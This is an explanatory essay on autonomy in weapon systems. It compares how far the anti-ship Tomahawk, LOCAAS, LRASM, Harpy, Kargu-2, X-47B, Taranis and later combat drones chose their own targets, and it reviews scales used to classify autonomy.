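The US Navy had faced the search problem in the early 1980s with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM). CSIS gives it a range of 460 kilometres and a 454-kilogram warhead. It was subsonic, so a target ship could travel a long way before the missile arrived.

The crew fired the anti-ship Tomahawk in the general direction of the target. According to *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, the missile began to weave from side to side at some distance from the ship's expected position. It used a passive receiver to search for the ship's radar emissions and its own radar to lock on to a ship it had detected.

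At 880 kilometres an hour, the missile would take 31 minutes to fly 450 kilometres (450 ÷ 880 = 0.51 hours). A ship making 30 knots (56 kilometres an hour) covers 28 kilometres in that time. If its course is unknown, it could be anywhere in a circle with a radius of 28 kilometres, an area of about 2,500 square kilometres.

This calculation assumes that the crew knew exactly where the ship was at launch. But a report from an aircraft or submarine may already be old, and the circle grows quickly as the report ages.

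| Age of the report at launch | Radius of the circle | Area | Merchant ships inside, at the world average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 28 km | 2,500 km² | 0.7 |
| 30 minutes | 56 km | 9,900 km² | 2.7 |
| 2 hours | 140 km | 61,000 km² | 17 |

The last column is based on roughly 100,000 merchant ships spread evenly over 361 million square kilometres of sea, or one ship for every 3,600 square kilometres. Real ships crowd into ports, straits and shipping lanes, so a circle in mid-ocean may be empty while one near the Strait of Hormuz may contain dozens. A circle may also contain fishing boats, a ferry, a neutral country's warship or a ship from the missile's own fleet. A large tanker can return a stronger radar echo than a destroyer, so a missile that chose the strongest echo might choose the tanker.

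The ship also keeps moving during the search. If the missile's radar covers a strip 20 kilometres wide (an assumed figure), the missile must fly at least 125 kilometres to cover the smallest circle in the table. This takes eight and a half minutes. In that time the ship can travel another eight kilometres, so the circle's area grows by more than 60 per cent.

A faster missile helps, because doubling its speed halves the distance the target can move during the flight and cuts the area it could be in to a quarter. Knowing the target's course also helps, but the Navy could not rely on having that information. The U.S. Naval Institute writes that identifying and targeting ships several hundred miles away was then beyond the fleet's capabilities, and that this version of the Tomahawk was short-lived as a result. The Navy removed it from its warships in 1994. It never fired one in combat, so there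 is no record of how often the missile would have found the right ship.

A more detailed target library can reduce the risk of hitting the wrong ship. Norway's Naval Strike Missile identifies a ship's class by comparing infrared images with silhouettes and three-dimensional models that operators make from photographs. Its maker, Kongsberg, puts the probability of an accidental attack on a civilian ship at close to zero. The method is a clear improvement on choosing targets by the size of their radar echo, but the estimate is the manufacturer's own and depends on good photographs and a clear view.

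### Why the Pentagon gave up LOCAAS

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired ballistic missiles from mobile launchers and drove away before aircraft could find them. The Pentagon responded with the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS. Work writes that it could fly 70 miles (113 kilometres), search a box of 62 square miles (160 square kilometres) and destroy any object whose signature matched its target library. If the targets were nearer, it would have more fuel left to search a larger area.

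LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. According to Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer. A radio link would have let a person check the target, but it would have made the weapon more expensive and given an enemy something to jam.

Its search area was only about a sixteenth of the TASM's smallest circle, but land is much more crowded than the sea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the area contains one launcher and 500 lorries, and that the software mistakes one lorry in 100 for a launcher. The weapon can then find six matches, five of them wrong. If it attacks the first match it finds, it has about one chance in six of hitting the launcher, even though its software classifies 99 per cent of the lorries correctly. If the area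 is twice as large, with 1,000 lorries but still one launcher, the chance falls to one in eleven.

Work presents the cancellation of LOCAAS as evidence that the US military will give up a promising weapon if it is too risky. Risk was probably part of the reason. SIPRI, citing an earlier study, reports that the Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times, but that technical problems and cost also contributed to the failure of LOCAAS and similar projects. Germany's TARES and Britain's BLADE, both loitering weapons designed to attack on their own, also never got beyond development.

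The Pentagon's 2012 directive later addressed the concern about time by requiring a weapon to complete its attack within the period its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request instructions from an operator.

### What did LRASM select in 2013?

Lockheed Martin developed the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM) with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in another attempt to solve the problem that the TASM had not solved. In the first flight test, in August 2013, a B-1 bomber released the missile off southern California. The missile, which carried a dummy warhead, followed a planned route, switched to its own guidance, and hit a moving, unmanned ship.

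DARPA said the guidance would let the missile find a specific target even with imprecise information about the target's position. In November 2014, however, the New York Times reported that in the test the missile lost contact with its operators halfway through the flight, as planned, and chose which of three ships to attack. The Pentagon maintained that the weapon was semi-autonomous because people had enough of a role in choosing the target. Mark Gubrud, who had criticised the 2012 directive, replied that the missile would operate autonomously while it searched for an enemy fleet.

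The two sides may have agreed about what the missile did. If its crew had loaded a description of one particular ship, the missile rejected two ships and recognised the third, much as a homing missile with a better seeker might. If the crew had loaded a general description of an enemy warship, the missile chose its target. Lockheed and DARPA did not publish the description, so the test shows that the missile could tell one ship from others nearby, but not how narrowly a person had defined the target. SIPRI placed LRASM among the few guided missiles with some ability to select targets, but wrote that "details are scarce" and left it out of the detailed comparison.

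### Is a radar a safe kind of target?

Radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles seem to be among the safest targets for a machine to find and attack on its own. Civilians do not own them, whereas a lorry may be civilian or military. Each radar also gives off a distinctive signal when it is working, which makes it much easier to recognise than a parked launcher.

The original Harpy cannot reliably identify a target by frequency alone. Its seeker covers 2 to 18 gigahertz, which includes the frequencies of many airport radars, at just under 3 gigahertz, and ships' navigation radars, at about 3 and 9. The weapon has to rule these out by comparing other features of the signal, such as the pattern of pulses, with its library. The library's accuracy depends on the intelligence used to compile it.

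A match also identifies a model of radar but not its owner. Many countries bought the same Soviet air-defence equipment, so both sides in a war, and a neutral country next door, may use the same model. The crew then has to draw the patrol area so that the Harpy stays away from the wrong radars.

The Harpy's biggest weakness is that its seeker detects a radar but not what surrounds it. A mobile radar parked beside a block of flats emits the same signal as one in an empty field. A Harop operator could see the flats and abort the attack, but the Harpy would dive, and its warhead would explode above the ground, where the blast could reach the residents. An attack can also kill the radar's crew, who often work close to the antenna, though they are soldiers and generally lawful targets in war.

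These problems get worse the longer the weapon flies. The crew may know that an area is empty of civilians when it launches a Harpy, but two hours later refugees could arrive or the two sides could agree to a ceasefire, and nobody could send the weapon new information. A version that flies for nine hours relies on what the crew knew at launch for more than three times as long.

Work considered an accidental attack by CAPTOR, the American submarine-hunting mine, extremely unlikely because the deep sea contains no civilian objects and friendly submarines knew where the mines were. The Harpy also attacks a narrow kind of target, but it flies over land, where people live. Letting it attack automatically is reasonably safe at an isolated site that the crew has recently checked, but much less safe in a town or late in a long flight.

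### Loitering munitions since 2013

In 2017 SIPRI found only four operational loitering munitions that could find, track and attack targets by themselves. All were Israeli: the Harpy, the Harpy NG, the Harop and the smaller Orbiter 1K. The count left out weapons that stay in the air for 30 minutes or less, including many that soldiers carry in backpacks. It included the Harop, whose autonomous mode is doubtful.

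The Harpy is still the best-documented case. IAI's October 2025 brochure, *HARPY*, calls it "fully autonomous and independent", and IAI's product page adds that crews can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. The brochure is weak evidence of how well the weapon works, since it claims more than 40 years of field experience for a weapon that first flew in 1989, and unmatched success in combat without naming a battle. It is better evidence of what IAI designed the Harpy to do. Defense Update, Scharre and Horowitz, and SIPRI all describe the same autonomous behaviour, though their accounts draw partly on one another and on IAI.

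The Mini Harpy, which IAI introduced in 2019, could search for more than radars because it combines a radar-hunting seeker with a camera. On its product page, IAI lists a range of 100 kilometres, an endurance of at least 80 minutes and a 7-kilogram warhead. The weapon can be used with an operator in the loop, with "Fully Autonomous operation as an option". In the 2025 brochure, IAI claims that it can automatically search for and attack fixed and moving targets "of all types".

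If the automatic attack option applies to targets the camera finds, the Mini Harpy can choose vehicles and buildings as well as radars, and most of the reasons for considering the Harpy relatively safe do not apply to it. IAI does not say whether it does. Army Recognition (2025) repeats the claim of automatic attack, but also reports that an operator uses the camera to find the target after a radar shuts down, and that the maker emphasises a person's role in the decision to fire. Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, a paper for the campaign against such weapons, thought the autonomous mode most likely meant attacking without human approval, but said the details were unclear.

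Kayser also explains that brochures can overstate or understate autonomy. Some companies use the word to make a product sound advanced, while others stress human control because they know about the political debate. Many loitering munitions reportedly need an operator to approve each strike. The head of the company that makes the Drone 40, an Australian weapon small enough to fire from a grenade launcher, said it would never attack without human confirmation, although it can identify and track targets by itself. This is company policy, and a software update could allow the weapon to attack without confirmation.

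The most famous claim of an autonomous attack concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting a year earlier, in which forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the weapons used to hunt these troops. It called the drone a lethal autonomous weapons system and wrote that such systems were programmed to be able to attack without a data link to an operator.

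The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 was in an autonomous mode during a particular attack, or that one had killed anybody, though many news reports presented its account as the first known case of a drone choosing to kill a person. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious interest in denying this, but the panel published no flight records, video or recovered software to show otherwise, and wreckage could show only that a Kargu-2 was there, not whether a person had chosen its target.

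## What could the combat drone prototypes of 2013 decide?

The prototypes that looked most like killer robots could decide less than the Harpy. The US Navy's X-47B could abandon a landing by itself but never showed an ability to choose a target. Britain's Taranis was meant to search for targets, but it needed a person's approval before attacking one. The prototypes alarmed people more than the Harpy did, partly because a Harpy destroys itself in its only attack, whereas a jet could return, reload and attack again.

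### The X-47B's mouse clicks

Northrop Grumman built two X-47Bs, tailless jets with a wingspan of 19 metres and a range of more than 2,100 nautical miles (3,900 kilometres). The operator used a keyboard and mouse instead of the stick that a Reaper pilot steers with. Popular Science's *What The X-47B Reveals About The Future Of Autonomous Flight* explains that the operator picked a point on a map and the onboard computer worked out how to fly there, including how to bank in the turns. The operator could also click to start a stored mission and watch the aircraft take off, fly the mission and return. In IEEE Spectrum's *X-47B will do it all with a mouse click*, a Northrop vice president advised people to stop thinking of the aircraft as "remotely piloted".

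The stored instructions also covered faults. If the computer detected a problem with its path to the deck, it could break off the approach and fly a set pattern round to try again. An officer on deck could also order it to break off. People knew how the aircraft would respond to a given fault but not when a fault would occur, so Popular Science slightly overstated their knowledge when it concluded that they always knew exactly what the aircraft was doing.

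Landing on an aircraft carrier is hard because the deck rolls and pitches while the ship moves forward. Human pilots rely on lights and spoken instructions, which the X-47B could not use. Instead, the ship and the aircraft exchanged their positions 100 times a second. The gap between them closed at about 60 metres a second, so the aircraft came only about 60 centimetres closer between messages. Over a satellite link with a two-second delay, it would have come about 120 metres closer before a distant pilot saw the effect of a correction.

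On 10 July 2013, an X-47B landed twice on the USS *George H.W. Bush* off Virginia. On the third approach, when it was about four miles behind the ship, one of its three navigation computers produced a result that differed from the other two. According to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Northrop Score Historic First With Successful X-47B Drone Carrier Landing* (2013), the aircraft broke off the landing without human intervention, flew past the ship and reported the fault. Its controllers then sent it to an airfield ashore.

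Two computers still agreed, so the aircraft could navigate. But if one of them had also failed, the software would have had no third result to show which was right, and people were working on the deck ahead.

*Drone Glitch Nixed Last Carrier Landing* (2013) instead reports that someone told the aircraft to abort. Both articles rely on Rear Admiral Mat Winter, who ran the Navy's drone programmes. Breaking Defense is probably right, because its account came from a detailed briefing the next day and separates the computer's decision to abandon the landing from a person's decision about where the aircraft should go next. The other article seems to have merged the two.

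The Aviationist (2013) discussed what would have happened if the aircraft had made the wrong decision. Turning away for no reason would have wasted some fuel, while carrying on with bad navigation might have killed people, so the designers could program it to turn away whenever the computers disagreed. Such a rule is harder to write for a weapon that defends a ship, because holding fire can also kill people.

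A fourth attempt on 15 July also failed. FlightGlobal reported that the second X-47B turned back with a minor fault in its test instruments, leaving the programme short of its landing goal. NAVAIR's *X-47B returns to Pax River concluding historic carrier demonstration phase*, an announcement by the Navy's aircraft development command, lists 16 approaches to the ship over eight months: nine touch-and-go landings, five planned tests of breaking off an approach, and two full landings. These add up to 16, so the total appears to leave out the unplanned failures.

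The last test objective, refuelling in the air, also required precise flying. On 22 April 2015, an X-47B flew up behind a tanker over Chesapeake Bay, steered its fuel probe into a basket at the end of the tanker's hose, and took on more than 4,000 pounds (1,800 kilograms) of fuel. NAVAIR's *Fueled in flight* describes this as the first time an uncrewed aircraft had refuelled in flight.

The X-47B's two weapon bays could hold a combined 4,500 pounds (2,040 kilograms). The Navy included them so that the prototype would fly like a future combat aircraft, and according to Popular Science they only ever held ballast or extra test sensors. The Navy never demonstrated the aircraft finding, identifying or selecting a target. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that people remained "on the loop" with the X-47B. Because the aircraft made no attacks, that phrase described how people supervised its flying.

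### Three accounts of Taranis

Taranis was about the size of a Hawk, the RAF's small training jet. It first flew on 10 August 2013, for 15 minutes, and made several more flights that year, the longest lasting about an hour. The UK government kept the flights secret until February 2014, when the Ministry of Defence published *First flight trials of Taranis aircraft*.

When Heyns told the UN in April 2013 that Taranis "can autonomously search, identify and locate enemies", the drone had never flown and was doing taxi trials on a runway in Lancashire. His source was the website of BAE Systems, the company leading the project, so his account is largely the maker's description of a design.

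BAE had described that design in 2007, when project director Chris Allam said in SpaceWar's *BAE Systems Led UCAV Programme Breaks New Ground* that Taranis would fly to a search area, choose its own route around it, find the target and send images to an operator. Once authorised, it would attack and fly home by itself.

The test team gave more detail in AIN's *Taranis Flight Test Details Described* (2016). In its automatic mode, Taranis followed waypoints that set its speed, height and turns, and when to lower the wheels. The second test flight had 47 waypoints. At a chosen waypoint, the aircraft could switch to autonomous mode inside a box of airspace, where it planned its own route and used its sensor to look for objects such as vehicles or aircraft shelters. If it found an object that matched criteria people had set beforehand, it sent a picture to the mission commander. It set up an attack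 only if the commander approved. It then assessed the damage, and needed authorisation to attack again.

Until it sent the picture, Taranis worked much like LOCAAS, the cancelled American weapon designed to search a set area for anything matching its target library. LOCAAS would then have attacked, but Taranis had to wait for the commander. In the terms of the Pentagon's 2012 directive, the commander selected the target and the aircraft only proposed it, so Taranis had a human in the loop.

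The weakness of this arrangement is the commander's limited view of the target. A commander who sees one building picked out by the software knows less about its surroundings than a Reaper crew that has watched the place for hours. The commander can reject a bad proposal but may never learn what the software overlooked.

The Ministry of Defence said much less about the software. Its 2010 announcement, *New Taranis combat aircraft thunders into view*, called Taranis an autonomous aircraft but promised that any such system entering service would "at all times be under the control of highly trained military crews". The ministry's 2014 account mentions surveillance, marking targets and carrying out strikes, all "under the control of a human operator". That description would fit a Reaper equally well. It is consistent with BAE's account but does not mention that the aircraft was meant to do the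 searching.

BAE and Heyns both said that a person would authorise any attack on a target that Taranis had found, while the ministry promised human control only in general terms. Heyns wrote that Taranis could also defend itself against enemy aircraft, but he didn't mention whether a person would authorise this. The tests that BAE described were about avoiding threats. While Taranis was searching, the team would insert a simulated missile site to see whether the aircraft steered around it. According to Airforce Technology, only simulated weapon releases were scheduled for the demonstrator, so shooting down an attacker was at most something the design allowed for.

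This ambiguity soon carried over into a parliamentary debate. The Labour MP Nia Griffith said that Taranis could find enemies autonomously and defend itself against aircraft "without human intervention" (Hansard, 2013). Heyns had not used those words about Taranis, and Griffith left out the requirement for mission command to authorise an attack, which made Taranis sound considerably more independent.

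During the real test flights, a mission commander, a pilot, two other operators, a test engineer, a safety officer and five specialists staffed the ground station. The team could switch to a manual mode if something went wrong, but they used it for only 90 seconds, to check that it worked.

### nEUROn

France led a similar project, nEUROn, with Italy, Sweden, Spain, Greece and Switzerland. Dassault, the French manufacturer, first flew it in December 2012, eight months before Taranis. AIN's *UK Finally Reveals Flight Trials of Taranis UCAS* (2014) mentions the early flights and ground tests that measured how well radar could detect nEUROn. In 2015, nEUROn dropped a test bomb from its internal bay over a range in Sweden, which neither the X-47B nor Taranis is known to have done. The drop tested whether a stealthy aircraft could open its doors and release a bomb cleanly, and did not show that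 nEUROn could choose where to drop one.

### Why critics expected machines to choose targets

Noel Sharkey's concern about Taranis began with the industry's description of it. In a December 2006 press release, Smiths (2006), one of the project's contractors, described a demonstrator built around "a fully autonomous intelligent system". Sharkey, who started writing publicly about such weapons in 2007, noticed this phrase alongside references to "deep missions" and "deep target attack". In remarks quoted by Human Rights Watch, he asked whether the planes would choose and destroy their own targets. He asked this "because they certainly will not have the intelligence to discriminate between civilians and combatants".

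In Allam's 2007 description, the operator had to confirm the target, which partly answers the question. But the description also shows why critics were not reassured. An aircraft that can search a box, recognise a match and carry out an attack needs little more to do all three without approval. The remaining safeguard is an instruction to wait for the operator's reply, which a programmer could remove. A similar change would not let a Reaper attack on its own, because it had no software for choosing whom to attack.

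There was also a military reason to remove human approval. A stealth aircraft deep in enemy territory may have to stay off the radio to avoid detection, and the enemy may jam its link. An article posted by CSBA, a Washington defence think tank, argued that a future long-range drone would need to release weapons "without phoning home for a human operator's consent". Heyns listed the same problem among the reasons states might build autonomous weapons, and he had little faith in promises not to build them. He noted that governments had at first used both aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and had armed them later.

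BAE tried to solve the radio problem by keeping the silence short. At the 2016 Farnborough air show, the company demonstrated a simulated mission in which a drone went silent, found some missile sites and compared them with earlier intelligence. It then resumed contact so that the commander could review the target and grant permission. This approach could fail if a mobile launcher drove away before contact resumed, or if jamming lasted for hours.

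The case against the X-47B was weaker. On the day of its carrier landings, Human Rights Watch's *Daily Brief, 10 July* (2013) said that such advances highlighted the need for a ban on killer robots. But landing on a ship, which needs accurate positions and quick corrections, is poor evidence of progress on telling a fighter from a farmer, which needs an understanding of what people are doing. The landing brought an uncrewed combat jet closer, and the Navy planned to arm the next one. However, the critics' point about Taranis, that only a final approval was missing, did not apply to the X-47B.

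### What the British government promised

In March 2013, the British defence minister Lord Astor told the House of Lords that weapons "will always—always—be under human control" (Hansard, *Armed Forces*, 2013). Asked about Mantis, an earlier BAE drone advertised as "able to think for itself", he said the ministry no longer had any involvement in it.

In June, answering Griffith, the Foreign Office minister Alistair Burt said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". But he refused to turn this policy into a moratorium. According to Griffith, Britain had been the only state to oppose one at the UN in May. Burt argued that existing law already prevented the development of such weapons because robots could not comply with the law of war. That argument holds only as long as robots cannot comply. If a future Taranis could pass a legal review, only the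 policy would stop it.

The term "human control" was also imprecise. When another MP asked about ship defences that fire automatically, Burt replied that the human element was people setting the parameters. People also set parameters for Taranis: the box and the description of the target. A Taranis that attacked without human approval might therefore still have counted as under human control by Burt's standard.

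Astor later gave a much firmer answer, quoted in *UK "mindful of and working to define" meaningful human control* by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law. In British operations, Astor said, a person assesses each target, and "every release of weapons is authorised by a human". This rules out a Taranis that attacks without human permission, but it described British practice at the time and did not bind later governments. Drone Wars UK's *BAE Systems pushing ahead with autonomous drone targeting* reports that BAE executives told journalists the rules of engagement "could change", and that the company was working on the basis that Britain might one day want autonomous strikes.

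### How the forecasts turned out

People on all sides expected uncrewed combat jets to arrive sooner than they did. In 2007, the Los Angeles Times' *The autonomous warbird* raised the possibility of combat missions in the late 2010s. Fortune's *X-47B, the Navy's milestone drone* (2013) described UCLASS, the aircraft the Navy wanted next. It would carry 3,000 pounds (1,360 kilograms) of payload and strike targets up to 2,000 nautical miles (3,700 kilometres) from its carrier. Four companies were preparing bids.

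| Forecast | Reported by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Taranis will fly in 2010 | SpaceWar, 2007 | It flew in August 2013 |
| Combat missions are possible late in the 2010s | Los Angeles Times, 2007 | The X-47B never flew one, and the Navy built no armed successor |
| Half of the RAF will be drones by 2020 | A peer quoting an RAF officer, Hansard, 2013 | Nowhere near |
| Learjets, not X-47Bs, will carry out the refuelling trials | Popular Science, 2013 | An X-47B refuelled in 2015 |
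| UCLASS will be operational by 2020 | Popular Science, 2013 | The Navy chose a tanker instead |
| Britain and France will have advanced demonstrators by 2025 | AIN, 2016 | The two countries went separate ways |
| A third of Britain's combat aircraft will be remotely piloted around 2030 | Lord Astor, Hansard, 2013 | Not yet due |

Most of these forecasts failed because governments changed their minds. The Navy had an aircraft that could land on a carrier by 2013 and refuel in flight by 2015, but then decided it needed a tanker more than a bomber. Defense Industry Daily's *UCLASS to be Descoped for CBARS Conversion AKA MQ-25 Stingray* records the change. Boeing won the contract for the MQ-25 in 2018, and its test aircraft refuelled a crewed Navy fighter in 2021. The MQ-25 delivers fuel, so nobody has to authorise a weapon release.

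Taranis finished a third set of flights in August 2015, but the test team was not allowed to discuss the details. The programme had cost just over £200 million by 2016, up from the £124 million announced in 2007, and did not lead to a production aircraft. Britain joined Italy and Japan to build a new crewed fighter, and France joined Germany and Spain in a rival project. Of the three prototypes, nEUROn has the clearest descendant, a stealthy combat drone that France announced in 2024. The new drone will draw on nEUROn and accompany the Rafale fighter in the 2030s.

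### Armed jets in 2025 and 2026

Uncrewed jets that fire missiles now exist, but most are meant to accompany crewed fighters, a more modest role than the solo deep raids that worried Sharkey. The US Air Force calls its versions collaborative combat aircraft. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025. They are meant to carry air-to-air missiles and fly themselves while a fighter pilot or another operator gives them tasks. The Air Force says a person will decide whether to use a weapon. That is a policy choice, since the Pentagon's directive does not require a human in the loop.

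Turkey's Kizilelma, a jet built by the drone maker Baykar, shot down a jet-powered target drone in November 2025. It tracked the target with its own radar and fired a Turkish missile designed for targets too far away to see. The radar tracking and the hit are not evidence of who chose the target. A ground crew operates the aircraft, so a person probably gave the order to fire, but this is less well documented than the hit.

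The best public description of what a combat drone does and what people do comes from Australia. The Australian Department of Defence's *First flight Loyal Wingman* (2021) announced the first flight of a Boeing drone now called the MQ-28 Ghost Bat. In December 2025, an MQ-28 destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, a crewed fighter supplied the targeting data, the MQ-28 moved itself into position, and an operator aboard a crewed radar plane authorised the shot.

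In 2016, AIN expected the missions that BAE was simulating at Farnborough to be about 15 years away. The Australian test took place nine years later. It followed the sequence Allam described in 2007, in which the aircraft flies itself and a person authorises the attack, but the MQ-28 did less of the searching than Taranis was meant to do.

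## How did these systems differ in autonomy from remotely piloted drones?

They differed mainly in who chose the target. People chose every target a Reaper attacked, whereas the Phalanx, the Harpy, and Aegis at its most automatic setting could attack targets that nobody had individually approved. The two jet prototypes, the X-47B and Taranis, flew themselves much more than a Reaper did in 2013, but their computers did not decide what to attack.

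Engineers had been trying to rank differences in autonomy on a scale since the 1970s. Such scales described these weapons poorly because each weapon automated some tasks and left others to people.

### Scales of autonomy

The best-known scale comes from work on underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control undersea vehicles from a distance, and how that work changes with the degree of automation. Their scale has ten levels, which engineers usually quote in a later and slightly different wording:

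1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
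9. The computer acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

For a weapon, the important step is from level 5 to level 6. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, a level 5 weapon won't fire, but a level 6 weapon will.

BAE designed Taranis to work at level 5, since the aircraft proposed a target and attacked only if the commander approved. A Phalanx in automatic mode is close to level 6, although how long a person has to veto an attack depends on the speed of the incoming missile. A Harpy is at level 10 after launch, because nobody can call it off.

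The scale gives odd results for the other aircraft. When an X-47B abandoned a carrier landing in July 2013 and then reported the fault, it was operating at level 7. This ranks an unarmed aircraft turning away from a ship above a loaded gun in automatic mode. A Reaper is at level 1 when its crew fires a missile and at a much higher level when it loses its satellite link and flies a stored route home.

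The U.S. Department of Defense's 2011 roadmap used four broader levels:

- **Human operated:** a person makes all the decisions.
- **Human delegated:** the machine performs particular tasks, such as controlling its engine, once a person switches them on.
- **Human supervised:** a person gives general directions, and the machine can then start actions by itself within the tasks it has.
- **Fully autonomous:** a person sets goals, and the machine turns them into tasks and carries them out.

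At the Pentagon's top level of autonomy, "fully autonomous," a person could still change the goals or step in during an emergency, perhaps after a long delay. Nobody could do either with a Harpy in flight, so people had less control over it than over a system at that level.

In 2014 Noel Sharkey proposed five levels of human supervisory control that apply only to attacks:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting an attack.
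2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto.
5. A program selects a target and attacks without a person's involvement.

Sharkey accepted level 1, and level 2 if the person had time to think, but rejected the higher levels. He objected to level 3 because a person shown a single target is likely to approve it, a tendency called automation bias. The Pentagon would count Taranis, a level 3 design, as semi-autonomous, because under its 2012 directive a weapon is autonomous only from about level 4. Sharkey and the Pentagon therefore disagreed about whether a person who approves a computer's choice of target has chosen it.

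### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) advised the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy, a year after the roadmap set out four of them. The board is a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice. Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels and found them of little help to designers.

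One reason was that a machine rarely has a single level of autonomy, because a person may control some of its functions while a computer handles others. On a Reaper circling a village, the autopilot may hold the course while the sensor operator moves the camera by hand and the pilot decides whether to fire. The division of work also changes during a flight, as it did when Taranis reached its search area. Giving either aircraft one number for a whole mission would hide which functions a person controlled, and when.

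The Defense Science Board also thought that levels of autonomy made designers concentrate on the computer and neglect how it works with its operator. If a programme treats the levels as a series of goals, its engineers add whatever functions the next level requires. The board found that this produced machines with impressive individual functions that coped poorly with unexpected events.

It proposed that designers examine three other things:

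- **Ranks:** which tasks go to the computer and which to the vehicle operator, the section leader and the mission commander.
- **Phases:** how that division changes over a mission.
- **Trade-offs:** what the design gives up, since a program tuned for expected situations may give precise results in them and fail outside them.

This advice was for people who build and buy machines, and it came from a board whose task was to help the armed forces use autonomy "more aggressively". The board worried that alarming images of computers acting by themselves were slowing adoption, and it responded that people supervise every autonomous system at some level. That is true of the Harpy only if choosing its patrol area in advance counts as supervision.

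The board's criticism also applies much more strongly to a scale that rates a whole machine than to one that rates a single function. Sharkey's scale rates only the attack, so a Reaper's autopilot does not affect the drone's rating. But a ship can still have several ratings at once, because an Aegis crew can use several control modes together.

### Three dimensions instead of one scale

Scharre and Horowitz agreed with the board that levels were a dead end, but they still wanted a way to compare weapons. They argued that people use "autonomy" for three things that vary independently:

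- **The human-machine relationship:** whether a person is in, on or out of the loop.
- **The machine's complexity:** how elaborate its program is and how far one can predict its behaviour.
- **The function automated:** which task the machine performs, such as steering, finding a target or choosing one.

A more complex machine is not necessarily freer to attack on its own. Landing a jet on a moving ship almost certainly took more elaborate software than checking the few conditions that make a Phalanx fire, but only the Phalanx could attack by itself.

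The function matters because one machine can be autonomous in some tasks and not in others. A self-driving car steers and brakes by itself, but a passenger still chooses the destination. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that a weapon can get better at avoiding threats, planning its route or recognising its target without becoming an autonomous weapon, as long as a person still chooses what it attacks. They suggested "human-targeted" and "self-targeted" as clearer names than "semi-autonomous" and "autonomous", but the new names did not catch on. In these terms, a Reaper is human-targeted and a Harpy is self-targeted.

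SIPRI researchers Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) also focused on functions. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, they advised diplomats to discuss "autonomy in weapon systems" instead of arguing about which weapons were autonomous as a whole. The International Committee of the Red Cross had similarly defined autonomous weapons by their "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

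A weapon's danger also depends on factors that have little to do with autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz mention whether it moves, how large an area it covers, whether it attacks objects or people, and how destructive it is. A malfunctioning bomber could do far more harm than a malfunctioning machine gun, even if both ran the same targeting program.

### Six systems compared

The Phalanx and Aegis entries below describe each system's most automatic mode. The Taranis entry describes BAE's design, because the test aircraft made no real attacks.

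| System | Who flies or aims | Who selects the target | Who decides to fire | Who can stop it | Class of target | Area and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper | Crew by remote control, helped by an autopilot | People | People | The crew, even after launch, by moving the laser | Anything the crew can see, including people | Wherever it flies, for 18 hours or more |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | Computer | Computer | Computer | A supervisor, using an override | Fast objects approaching the ship, including aircraft | Opens fire at about 3.6 km, as long as the mode is on |
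| Aegis, Auto-Special | Computer | Computer, using the crew's rules | Computer, if the firing key is at green | The crew, with the key or by destroying the missile in flight | Any contact that matches a rule | The range set in the rule, as long as it is active |
| Harpy | Computer | Computer, using a target library | Computer | Nobody after launch | Radars of listed types | A patrol area set before launch, for about two hours |
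| X-47B | Computer, on routes that people set | No targets | No attacks | Operators, or an officer on deck during a landing | None | A range of 3,900 km |
| Taranis (design) | Computer | A commander, from what the aircraft finds | A commander | The commander, by refusing permission | Objects that match set criteria, such as vehicles | A search box set by people |

"Computer" in the firing column means nobody approved the individual shot. People still made decisions earlier, when a captain activated an Aegis rule or a crew loaded a Harpy's target library.

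The Taranis row is open to dispute. Boulanin and Verbruggen list the aircraft as able to find and attack targets autonomously. Their SIPRI entry may describe what the aircraft could do if someone removed the need for permission. The test team's account is more detailed and probably the better guide to the design.

The Reaper could attack the widest range of targets in the table, but people chose its targets. The weapons that selected targets automatically were limited to a much narrower range of objects, which made mistakes less likely, though a loosely written Aegis rule could cover a great deal. The risk of a mistake also depends on the area covered. A Phalanx opens fire at 3.6 kilometres, and a circle of that radius covers about 41 square kilometres. An Aegis rule with a radius of 30 kilometres covers about 2,800 square kilometres, nearly 70 times as much, so it is far more likely to include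 an aircraft that has nothing to do with the fight.

The time between a person's last decision and the attack also differed. A Reaper pilot made that decision less than a minute before the missile hit, while a Harpy's crew made it at launch, perhaps two hours before the drone dived at its target.

### Movement and targeting are independent

The table shows most clearly that how well a machine moves by itself is almost no guide to whether it chooses its own targets. The X-47B could land itself on a ship but did not attack anything, while the Phalanx is bolted to the deck and fires by itself. The Harpy both flew and attacked by itself. The Reaper has since gained automatic take-off and landing, but not the ability to attack by itself.

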